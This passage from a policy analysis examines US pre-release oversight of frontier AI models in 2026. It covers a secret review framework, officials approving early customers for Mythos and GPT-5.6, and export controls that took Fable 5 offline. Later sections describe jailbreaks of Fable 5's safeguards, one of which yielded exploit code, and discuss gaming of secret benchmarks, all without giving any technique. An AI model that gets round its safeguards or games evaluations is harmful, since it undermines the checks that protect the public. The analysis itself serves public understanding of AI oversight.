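Ordinary customers wait 58 days after the government first gets access, almost twice the figure in the order. Under the May draft, partners could have had to wait until 2 May. The partner stage might also be shorter than the four weeks assumed here. OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which went to partners before the framework existed, spent 13 days in that stage. If officials found a dangerous flaw on 1 March, section 3 would not stop the developer from opening the model to partners two days later. Officials would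 have to persuade the company or use a different law.

### The framework nobody outside can read

The administration met its own deadline for the framework, which an official confirmed was finished on 3 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, the White House discussed it with a selected group of companies. Forlini's sources said the attendees included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller firms.

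Most accounts of the framework's contents come from unnamed sources. Several told Axios, in *Scoop*, that it defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that it excludes open models. An unnamed source told Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk" was clearly defined. The reported wording is also broader than the order's purely cyber test. Officials may intend the NSA's threshold to make the definition precise, but the wording could equally cover a model because of its biological capabilities.

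According to Axios' sources, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment during the 30 days, with detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review, and "employees" would have only limited access. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. That would be a major restriction, since companies use unreleased models for their own research. The word could also mean government employees, which would fit the order's security and insider-risk requirements for government access. The public accounts don't make clear which reading is right.

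Officials reportedly asked companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Testing late is more informative, because a model can change a lot near the end of training and its safeguards may not exist earlier. But it also makes a bad result harder to deal with, because the developer may have already promised the model to customers and has little time to retrain it before the planned launch. The request is somewhat at odds with the order, which lets developers approach the government about models still under development.

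A lawsuit has produced somewhat firmer information. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September. The group also wanted to know which companies participated and what legal authority the government relied on, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). On 30 October the government said it would withhold everything. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), an article on a small news site, summarises the accompanying index, which describes 30 records totalling 60 pages. They include a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, and a draft executive order from 24 May, which the government cites as the record on its legal authority.

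The other 28 records, nearly all of them emails, notified AI developers which trusted partners the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. They run from 25 June to 17 September, so officials began clearing partners about five weeks before the date on the framework. The index also shows that officials drew the lists of cleared partners from confidential customer lists sent to the National Cyber Director's office. This supports the order's description of joint selection, at least in outline, but doesn't show how often officials rejected a customer or what happened when a developer disagreed.

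The government had not published the framework or announced a revision by early December. The White House has promoted a separate voluntary accord, which six technology companies signed on 29 September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December officials and the companies set deadlines for external auditors, internal controls and board committees. The statement it summarises contains nothing about the pre-release framework. One of the officials most familiar with that framework is also being replaced. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* reports that Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer, is succeeding National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, who implemented the June order. Because the framework is unpublished, outsiders cannot tell which of his practices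 it requires and which a successor could drop.

### Why a developer might not feel free to refuse

The order contains no penalty for companies that decline to participate. But Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* warns that participation may become almost mandatory, because declining could attract national security scrutiny and damage a company's reputation.

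Export controls are the most obvious source of pressure. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used them to force Anthropic's Fable 5 offline. Two weeks after that, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 launch at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the progressive Center for American Progress, calls the action against Anthropic an implicit threat to every later frontier model and says OpenAI certainly took note. That is an inference from the order of events, and OpenAI's announcement mentioned only a request from the government and continuing engagement with it. But even without an explicit threat, a company that has watched officials force a competitor's main product offline has good reason to show them its own before launch.

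The government also buys AI. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum directing national security agencies to work with industry on making the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The NSA, whose director decides which models are covered, is part of the Defense Department, a customer that developers want to please. According to the Center for American Progress, the department has been fighting Anthropic since February and tried to designate it a "supply chain risk", a label that can lead to a company losing defence work. That dispute began over a contract for AI services, not pre-release review, so it shows how far the department will go against a supplier, but not that it would punish a developer for declining review.

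A developer that submits its model early can also plan its launch around a 30-day window and hear objections while it can still fix something. One that stays out might launch sooner, but risks an intervention after customers have built the model into their work. Many companies would choose the predictable delay even if they thought intervention was unlikely. But the order doesn't promise that the government won't intervene after a review, which weakens the benefit.

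The administration's answer rests on the order's terms, under which the company chooses whether to submit a model, there is no licence for officials to refuse, and the developer decides whether to launch. Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully have imposed a licensing system this way in any case, because it would have needed an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new one from Congress. Officials have since put even more emphasis on voluntary action. *National cyber director* (Starks, 2026) reports that Cairncross warned against overregulation on 1 October and wanted the government and industry to work together more closely. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) interprets the September accord as a move away from the June approach, towards what Trump called "self-policing".

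Opponents of regulation are among those who find this unconvincing. *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 26 June 2026) claims that events had confirmed its author's original view of the order as an involuntary preapproval system. Nolan quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, telling his readers to expect a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under President Biden.

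Both sides have a point. The order leaves a developer legally free to skip the review, but the government has enough other power to make skipping it risky. The size of that risk is hard to judge from cases in which companies cooperated. A better test would be whether a major developer could decline the review, launch a strong model and face no retaliation. The Congressional Research Service also sees the opposite risk, that a voluntary system will miss models it is meant to catch if important developers decline, the criteria are too narrow, or 30 days is too short to find the dangers.

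### Secrecy and the advantage to large firms

The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, which it does not require officials to publish. The government withheld all seven pages of the framework, citing national security and the confidentiality of internal deliberations, among other grounds. According to Bot Mutiny, the government's letter claimed that disclosing protected material could cause "grave damage to national security".

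There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. Hostile states would learn from a published benchmark which attacks American agencies worry about and which ones they can't yet measure. Developers could also train their models on the test questions, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would then reveal little about real attacks. OpenAI worried about this with its own results on ExploitBench. A developer that knew the exact threshold could also aim to score just below it.

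The case for secrecy is weaker for the review procedure than for the benchmark. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, quoted in The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026), accepts that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but sees none for hiding how the programme works. Publishing who runs the review, what a developer must hand over and how it can contest a decision would help an attacker very little. The Daily Signal reports that defenders of the secrecy also said the document is still changing, but that is a reason to publish dated versions, as Anthropic does with its safety policy.

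More than two dozen organisations, from Americans for Prosperity on the right to Public Citizen on the left, asked Trump on 9 September to release the framework. In their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they concede that some parts may have to stay confidential, but ask for the standards, requirements, structure and operational details, partly so that Congress can draw on them when it writes its own rules. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of a bill on frontier AI, wants a civilian agency, rather than the national security agencies, to review models before launch, and to do so in public view.

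It is harder to judge whether the list of trusted partners should be secret. Attackers might target a hospital or utility if they knew it had early access to a powerful model, and a customer list is commercially sensitive. But Anthropic named its main Glasswing partners in April, so secrecy is not always necessary. The Center for American Progress worries that hidden lists make favouritism possible. It imagines officials giving the Republican National Committee early access before an election while excluding its Democratic counterpart, or holding back a company while letting a competitor in which the president's family had invested go ahead. Both cases are hypothetical, but outsiders would struggle to detect either one if the lists were withheld.

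Smaller developers have a different complaint. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, writes that the administration generally left small and open-source firms out of its conversations, although Forlini's sources did see some smaller companies at the August meeting. A large developer that has attended the briefings knows what officials want to see and whom to call, so it can prepare the tests and paperwork while it trains the model. A newcomer might have to work this out just before launch, with fewer lawyers and less money to cover a delay. Nolan also reports a worry that customers will come to prefer models that appear to have government approval, even though the order creates no seal of approval.

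Review could also help companies with less advanced models catch up, because they avoid its burdens. It takes up the leading companies' time, and the Congressional Research Service notes that it may expose them to probing questions about how they designed and trained their models. Whether review helps or hurts smaller competitors more depends partly on how often officials use the full 30 days and whether they give newcomers the same help as established firms. Companies that attended the briefings may have some idea of how officials will handle this, but their smaller competitors have no text to consult.

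## What changes when officials help choose a model's first users?

Executive Order 14409 invites developers to choose trusted partners together with officials. Before Trump signed it in June, the White House had kept Anthropic from giving more organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. Later that month, officials went further and individually approved the first customers for OpenAI's GPT-5.6. They did not publish an order in either case.

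### The refusal to widen access to Mythos Preview

About 50 organisations, including several American banks, had Mythos Preview in April, and other banks were trying to catch up. In a Reuters report carried by Cyprus Mail (2026) on 26 April, an unnamed source said Anthropic aimed to extend access to European and British banks, and a second source thought European banks might have the model within days.

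The White House objected that same week. The Wall Street Journal broke the story, which also appeared in the Hindustan Times as *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*. According to people familiar with the talks, Anthropic had proposed adding about 70 companies and organisations, for a total of about 120, and officials told the company they opposed this because of security concerns. Lowenkron and Anderson (2026) separately confirmed the story with an administration official for Bloomberg, in *White House opposes Anthropic plan to expand Mythos AI technology access*. Neither report names the 70. The blogger thezvi wrote in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* that the European Union was pressing Anthropic to admit its key firms and that the White House was refusing to allow it. European banks were probably on the list, given the Reuters report, but no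 official has said their nationality was the problem.

The security concern had some basis. On the day Anthropic announced its limited release, a small group from a private online forum gained access to Mythos without permission, according to Lowenkron and Anderson. Access can leak from any organisation that has it, so giving it to fewer organisations is safer even if all of them are honest.

Some officials also feared, according to one of the Journal's sources, that Anthropic didn't have enough computing power to serve 70 more organisations without hampering the government's own use of the model. The government was protecting its supply as a customer, not judging whether the 70 could be trusted. Unlike any other customer, it could keep out organisations that would compete for the same computing power. Yet not all of its own agencies were ready to use the model. As late as 10 June, Kelley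 and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* that agency technology leaders had no clear direction from the White House on how to get the model and use it.

In *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (2026), Schaefer wrote on 12 May that European banks, software companies and governments could not test their defences against Mythos. The Next Web reported that no European government had access and that euro-area finance ministers met to discuss this. At the end of May, European Commission officials planned to visit Anthropic in San Francisco to ask for the model, according to Bloomberg Government's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026).

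On 2 June, the day Trump signed the executive order, Anthropic expanded the programme after all. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new organisations, following what the company called several weeks of close collaboration with existing partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. The countries involved include France, Germany, Japan and India, according to a Financial Times list cited in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. The newspaper's source described the countries as friendly to the United States. At the start of June, the EU's cybersecurity agency became the first EU body to get access, according to PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban*.

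The refusal therefore lasted about five weeks, and Anthropic then admitted twice as many organisations as it had first proposed. Officials may have used the time to check the new partners, or Anthropic may have found more computing power, but the public accounts don't show which.

### Why Anthropic complied

Officials told Anthropic they opposed its planned expansion, and Anthropic dropped the plan for the time being. None of the reports mentions a legal power that would have let the White House stop the expansion. The company declined to comment, so we can only infer its reasons.

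Anthropic was trying to repair its relationship with the administration while fighting the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" designation in two court cases. On 17 April, Amodei had met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, and Axios reported that both sides called the meeting productive. The White House was also preparing guidance that would let agencies get around the designation and use new Anthropic models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Seventy more users of a restricted model mattered much less to Anthropic than better relations with the administration. The company had also announced that Mythos was too dangerous for general release, which made it awkward to argue publicly that officials were being too careful.

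thezvi doubted that the expansion was legally any of the White House's business, but agreed that Anthropic would have been unwise to find out what happened if it went ahead. He also cited Neil Chilson, who thought this particular refusal did little harm but worried about the precedent. Chilson's argument is that arbitrary, informal decisions can be worse than formal regulation because they favour people with connections.

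An informal refusal is easy to reverse, as the June expansion showed. But it has no expiry date and leaves a court very little to review. The 70 organisations were in a weaker position than Anthropic because they weren't part of the conversation and may not have known that officials had discussed them.

### GPT-5.6 and its 20 approved customers

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before the launch. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, the company knew it might have to stagger the release, but did not expect officials to approve each customer or to limit the launch to around 20 partners.

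Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. A source said that the model had "Mythos-like" capability and that the government now handled models that capable in this way.

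Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 24 June and wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, which relies on reporting by The Information, describes the call as a warning not to proceed without sign-off from more agencies, even though OpenAI had already shared its plan with senior officials. Twelve days before the call, Lutnick's department had forced Anthropic's Fable 5 offline.

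Accounts differ on what officials did with the customer list. Altman wrote in a memo to staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". Publicly, OpenAI said only that it had shared its partners' participation with the government. The company told Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, that it sent names and the government gave feedback. "Feedback" could mean anything from a comment to a veto. Altman's memo supports the stronger reading, as do the withheld government emails about cleared partners, which begin on 25 June, the day before the preview.

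OpenAI complied but objected publicly that the process kept its best tools from many people who needed them, including "cyber defenders, and global partners". It assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three versions, as below the Critical threshold. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack. However, OpenAI said that such tests could not capture every way people might use the model, and gave this uncertainty as a reason for a phased release. It thus accepted the case for a limited first release but objected to the government's control over access.

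During the preview, CAISI tested the model while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch, and OpenAI released the model to everyone on 9 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, Altman said the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, and he called the government's technical abilities impressive.

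A White House official disputed that the government had given permission for a release. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that companies alone decide the timing and scope of a release. The official pointed to the part of the June order that rules out mandatory licensing.

The denial is accurate about the order, which did not require OpenAI to wait, but it describes the preview poorly. If OpenAI alone had decided the scope of the release, officials would have had no customers to clear, and OpenAI would probably not have chosen a limit that it criticised the same day it announced it. Altman's account is also more credible because he gave it to his own staff, whom he had little reason to mislead about who was deciding. OpenAI consented, but it did so shortly after the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic's model offline. According to The Decoder,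 officials had raised no objections when Anthropic announced its release plans, so OpenAI could not safely treat their silence as approval.

### Judging a model and choosing its customers

Officials who help choose a model's first users have to compare customers as well as judge the model. They must decide whether a bank needs the model more than a power company, whether a start-up can keep it secure, and whether a foreign firm should have it at all. The customers they approve get something valuable that others don't. A regulator that only tests the model doesn't have to make these choices. If its tests find that the model can break into a hospital's network, that result is the same whoever wants to buy the model, and the developer can respond with better safeguards.

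JPMorganChase was a Glasswing launch partner, while many of its European competitors had to wait. A bank that finds its own vulnerabilities first is safer from attack, and its staff learn to use a powerful model before the competition. This advantage existed before officials got involved. Anthropic had chosen its partners without seeking outside approval, and a company has its own reasons to favour large customers.

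A customer that one company turns away can try another. In May, when European banks had no access to Mythos, OpenAI offered them GPT-5.5 for testing systems, analysing code and simulating attacks. Payment Expert (2026) described GPT-5.5 as a close replacement for Mythos. But if the same officials approve both companies' lists of first users, the second application may go to the people who rejected the first.

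Control over the list can also affect independent testing. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that outside evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated. An evaluator who criticises the government's handling of AI might then depend on that government for permission to test the next model. No reported case involves a rejected evaluator, but a rejection would matter because evaluators' findings are most useful early, when the developer can still fix problems before public release.

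### Who gained and who waited

The restrictions helped different competitors at different times. OpenAI gained an opening with European banks when officials held back Anthropic's Mythos. In July, Anthropic had the advantage for eight days, offering Fable 5 to the public while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was still limited to partners. Meta and SpaceXAI also released updated models in the week of OpenAI's general launch. None of this shows that officials meant to help anyone. But AI companies compete over launches only weeks apart, so even a two-week wait has some commercial value to competitors.

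Allied governments found that good relations with Washington did not guarantee access. According to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), the Commission held talks with the administration in June, but at the start of July the EU was still trying to get Mythos through Glasswing and was using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. The EU and several European governments had just joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains. The State Department saw no contradiction, telling Combs (2026) in *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* that "ensuring American technology dominance and protecting critical technologies are not mutually exclusive".

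Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, wanted trusted countries to help set the controls instead of having controls imposed on them. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI developer Cohere said governments were concluding that they would work with the American ecosystem where they could and "build around what we can't". Cohere has a commercial interest in that view because it would like to sell them the alternative, but a country that has waited for permission to use a security tool has an obvious reason to want a second supplier. The August framework did not reassure foreign governments. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any of them could qualify as a trusted partner.

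Operators of critical infrastructure had the most to lose from waiting for access, because attackers could get a comparable model elsewhere and use it against them. The June expansion of Glasswing brought in organisations from power, healthcare and communications, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). By then the original 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Excluded operators got some of the benefit by installing fixes from Microsoft or the Linux Foundation for widely used software, but nobody else was searching the software that a utility had written for itself.

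Small firms had little chance of a place on a list of 20. CNA's *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access* noted that OpenAI didn't publish the names, so it isn't known how many got in. Some small firms had used the model before the preview. The head of MagicPath AI said at the general launch that he had been testing it for months, and the head of the chatbot platform T3 Chat wrote about how much he missed it when "we lost access". A developer can easily add a promising start-up to an informal test, but once the government has to clear each name, the developer has a reason to put forward large, well-known organisations that officials are unlikely to question. A small company that builds its product on OpenAI's models could then have two weeks less than a larger competitor to prepare for the new one.

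### The case for official selection, and the objections to it

The defence of official selection builds on Anthropic's argument for Glasswing, that defenders need a head start. The government has a claim to help decide who counts as a defender. Its intelligence agencies may know that a hostile state has broken into a company's network or that a customer's owners have hidden foreign ties, and they often can't share this with the developer. Officials can also look beyond a single developer's customers and see, for example, that two developers have both given access to banks but neglected water utilities.

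This is a good argument for consulting officials about particular customers, but it doesn't explain a limit of about 20, which also kept out organisations that no agency had reason to suspect. If the purpose was to give defenders a head start, officials would have wanted to include as many trustworthy ones as the developer could handle. The changes Altman praised came out of his company's exchanges with the government about the model, and those exchanges didn't require officials to approve customers.

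John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, warned Combs of a future in which a few people control a powerful technology "without democratic transparency and accountability". By then, at least 100 AI executives, cybersecurity experts and academics had written to Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross about the administration's actions. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser whom Roytburg and Nolan quote, argued that since Mythos the country had had an informal licensing regime with no consistent rules.

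Roytburg and Nolan report the critics' more specific complaint that the system has no published criteria and no appeal, which leaves room for discrimination. The two problems reinforce each other, because a company that doesn't know the criteria can't show that officials misapplied them or correct a mistake such as outdated information about its owners. No public evidence shows that officials favoured a friend or punished a critic in either episode. But nobody outside the process could check, because OpenAI did not disclose its preview partners and Anthropic declined to name the 150 organisations it added in June.

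Officials could easily fix some of this without exposing secrets. They could publish general criteria, give rejected customers a reason where security allows, set a deadline after which silence counts as approval, and name the partners once the model is on general sale. thezvi thinks some control over the release of the most powerful models may be necessary. He would prefer formal procedures that are hard to abuse, and sees CAISI as the obvious place to run them, but he expected the administration to improvise.

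### Gold Eagle and later models

In mid-July the White House launched a programme called Gold Eagle. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report from 17 July, claimed that Gold Eagle would let the White House decide which companies could use new models. According to the report, the government would have to explicitly approve each partner in future launches, which put the future of Glasswing and OpenAI's similar Daybreak programme in doubt. Two people told CNBC that the administration was dictating access, but only one, who was anonymous, made the claim about Gold Eagle. A White House official said again that the companies decide. Quartz (2026) and The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* repeated the claim but relied on CNBC, so they add no independent support.

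According to the White House (2026), Gold Eagle is a clearinghouse that collects reports of software vulnerabilities, ranks them and coordinates checks and repairs across government and industry. The announcement does not mention choosing a model's customers. CyberScoop reported that, according to a senior official, the programme would itself use closed models, including Mythos, to find vulnerabilities. The Next Web's *The White House’s Gold Eagle wants to patch cyber flaws* adds that the White House did not name the agency that runs the programme from day to day, and that nothing suggests the programme can force a company to fix a flaw.

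CNBC's source seems to have been right that officials would keep approving partners, but was probably wrong about the programme. The withheld emails about cleared partners continue until 17 September, two months after Gold Eagle launched. The companies also kept their own arrangements for giving their strongest cyber models to vetted organisations.

Officials' role in choosing the first users of particular later models is less clear. Astra went to some cybersecurity customers on 3 September, with other paying customers to follow, and Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* mentions no government approval. The emails cover that date, so officials may have cleared some of those customers, but the overlap in dates doesn't prove it. The last email also doesn't show that the practice ended in September, since the government compiled the records for a lawsuit and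 may have stopped searching there.

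## What happened when the US government forced a model offline?

US officials made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5, which was already on sale. Two weeks later, they slowed the release of GPT-5.6 before the public could use it. Much of what outsiders know about the Fable 5 withdrawal comes from unnamed officials and people close to Anthropic. These sources disagree about how serious the problem was and how hard each side tried to avoid a shutdown.

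### Three days on sale

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June 2026, alongside the less restricted Mythos 5 for selected partners. In the month before the launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the safeguards. Anthropic says the US government, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and several private organisations helped test those safeguards. It says the testing took thousands of hours in total and nobody found a universal jailbreak.

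The British testers at AISI found some kind of jailbreak. They needed hours to develop it for single exchanges and days to extend it to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent, according to Anthropic's model card, cited in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Anthropic, which didn't claim that its safeguards were perfect, launched the model anyway.

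Whether the government had agreed to the launch is disputed, and Anthropic's side has given two accounts. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic says the company had notified officials several times and they did not object. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Anthropic makes the stronger claim that it received explicit approval.

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, was also testing Fable 5 that week. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers documented a way past some of the safeguards and promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a scheduled call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day, adding that he was worried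 about the cyber capabilities of every company's frontier models. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) gives a different account, from a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. Axios reports that at least five other companies, which it does not name, also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

### The order of 12 June

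By Friday morning Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles were meeting about the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called the company at 1pm Eastern time and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving further details. Herrera and Nolan describe the demand slightly differently, as a choice between fixing the jailbreak and removing the models.

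According to the Anthropic source, the 90-minute deadline came before the export control order, although news reports often describe it as part of the order. The deadline would have passed at 2:30pm, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21pm, so the deadline was for a voluntary withdrawal. The order took effect immediately.

Amodei had three calls that afternoon with about half a dozen senior officials. He argued that the bypass was too specific to pose the same risk as a broad jailbreak. According to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), he asked for more time and information but did not commit to pulling the models, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

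Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a government licence before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, including those inside the United States, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, Lutnick warned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he didn't explain why this risk made the restrictions necessary. Export control experts questioned whether the law covered a model that people use remotely.

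Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut out everyone. That may have been what Lutnick wanted. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) cites a US official who said that Amodei called Lutnick back that night, having realised that the letter meant taking the models offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If so, the nationality rule was a legal means of shutting the models down for everyone, and better identity checks would not have satisfied the government.

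The programmer Simon Willison recorded the shutdown with a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model last replied just before 9:58pm, and a minute later the script got an error message recommending Opus 4.8. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic took a little over four and a half hours to comply.

### Eighteen days to the lifting, nineteen to general access

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday. They met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June, but the talks ended with the controls still in place. Officials still believed that users could disable some of Fable 5's safeguards and reach its more powerful cyber capabilities, according to a Wired report quoted in Political Wire's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds with the White House* (2026). According to press accounts at the time, officials insisted on safeguards that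 nobody could bypass. Many security experts think no current model can meet that standard, and the government eventually accepted a weaker one.

The US official told Axios that Anthropic wanted to show it had already solved the problem and was only fine-tuning. In the official's account, CAISI and the NSA tested Anthropic's changes and judged them insufficient, so the company made more. The heads of the agencies involved then approved the changes one after another.

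*Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on 26 June that the talks had made "significant progress", and let the company restore Mythos 5 first, to a set of US organisations. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Axios calls the episode a 20-day showdown, which is correct if one includes both the first and last days.

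Mythos 5 returned first, although it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5. Officials could approve each organisation that received it, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5, which depended entirely on its safeguards to stop misuse.

### How serious was the bypass?

Nobody disputes that the Amazon researchers got past one of Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. In its first statement, on 12 June, Anthropic mentioned only "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". It mentioned the exploit code in its post of 30 June.

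By then Anthropic had run comparisons, and it reports that less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it lists for the exploit demonstration could reproduce it, including Haiku 4.5, a small model. If this is right, an attacker could more easily have used other models to get everything the Amazon researchers got from Fable 5.

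However, the comparison covers only the results in Amazon's report, not what the same bypass might have produced on harder software, where the weaker models would fail and Fable 5 might not. Anthropic states that the bypass exposed no capability unique to Mythos-class models, but its post contains no tests on harder targets. The government seems to have been worried about what the bypass could produce on such targets. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they didn't reach the level set by Mythos. On that view, a way around a very capable model's safeguards is dangerous even if the first people to use it find only minor things.

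Anthropic's own rules also make the exploit code harder to dismiss. In a later post on its safeguards, Anthropic lists exploit development as a "high-risk" activity that Fable 5 should block, though security professionals do it every day. Yet it describes what the bypass unlocked as routine defensive work. An official could reasonably see the exploit code as the failure of a safeguard. The company may still be right that the case was minor, since code that exploits a simple, known flaw is far less serious than a new attack on a bank.

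Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, is the only named outsider known to have seen the report. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents and that defenders need exactly this kind of help from AI. Her opinion is the closest to an independent one, although Anthropic chose to show her the report and she is not known to have repeated the tests.

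She also signed an open letter to Lutnick and Cairncross, published on Sunday 14 June by a group led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief. Bracy, in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, counted nearly 80 signatories, and SC Media later put the number above 100. The signatories wrote that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", and that security teams used several other models for the same work daily. They also argued that the order took the best tools away from defenders while Chinese open-weight models were only months behind, and asked for an open, scientific process for judging such risks. The Amazon paper is not public, according to *Cybersecurity vets protest ‘dangerous’ US government ban on Anthropic’s most powerful models* (2026), so most signatories were probably relying on other people's descriptions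 of it. They were well placed to judge what other models can do in ordinary security work, but less so to judge this bypass.

A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof". The US official who spoke to Axios said the government also ran its own tests. The accounts don't describe what the NSA's review or the tests found. On 26 June, CNAS still described the severity of the jailbreak as contested.

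Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agrees that they are "extraordinarily strong". This is hard to reconcile with the report that CAISI rejected the company's first fixes, unless CAISI thought the safeguards were strong in general but left this one gap, which is quite plausible. But Anthropic is reporting praise for its own product, and it doesn't describe the tests.

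No independent party has publicly checked the main technical claims on either side, including Anthropic's comparison with weaker models, the NSA's review and the government's own tests. An outside laboratory with the Amazon paper and access to the models could check Anthropic's comparison by running the same tasks on each model. On the public evidence, Anthropic has the stronger case about the results in the report, because it named the models it tested and Moussouris broadly agrees with it, but it has not shown that the bypass could never have produced anything worse.

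### A last resort?

Officials say they did not want to use export controls. A senior White House official, quoted by Politico and again by Bracy, called them "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic first responded that there was no real issue and that it would do nothing. A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to resolve the problem.

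The two accounts are closer than they seem. Amodei asked for more information, and Anthropic says the government had given it only verbal evidence. Officials who were sure of the danger could easily have heard his request as a refusal. A few hours is very little time to reproduce a security finding and decide whether to withdraw a product. But Anthropic already knew about the bypass from Amazon and could have paused Fable 5 for a weekend while its engineers investigated. The administration's side told Axios that a pause or a fix would have prevented the order. That can't be tested, but a weekend offline would have cost Anthropic much less than 19 days offline.

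The bypass also doesn't explain the whole order. The Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, but the order covered Mythos 5 too, which had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners. A rule about foreign nationals is a strange response to a jailbreak, since American criminals can also use one.

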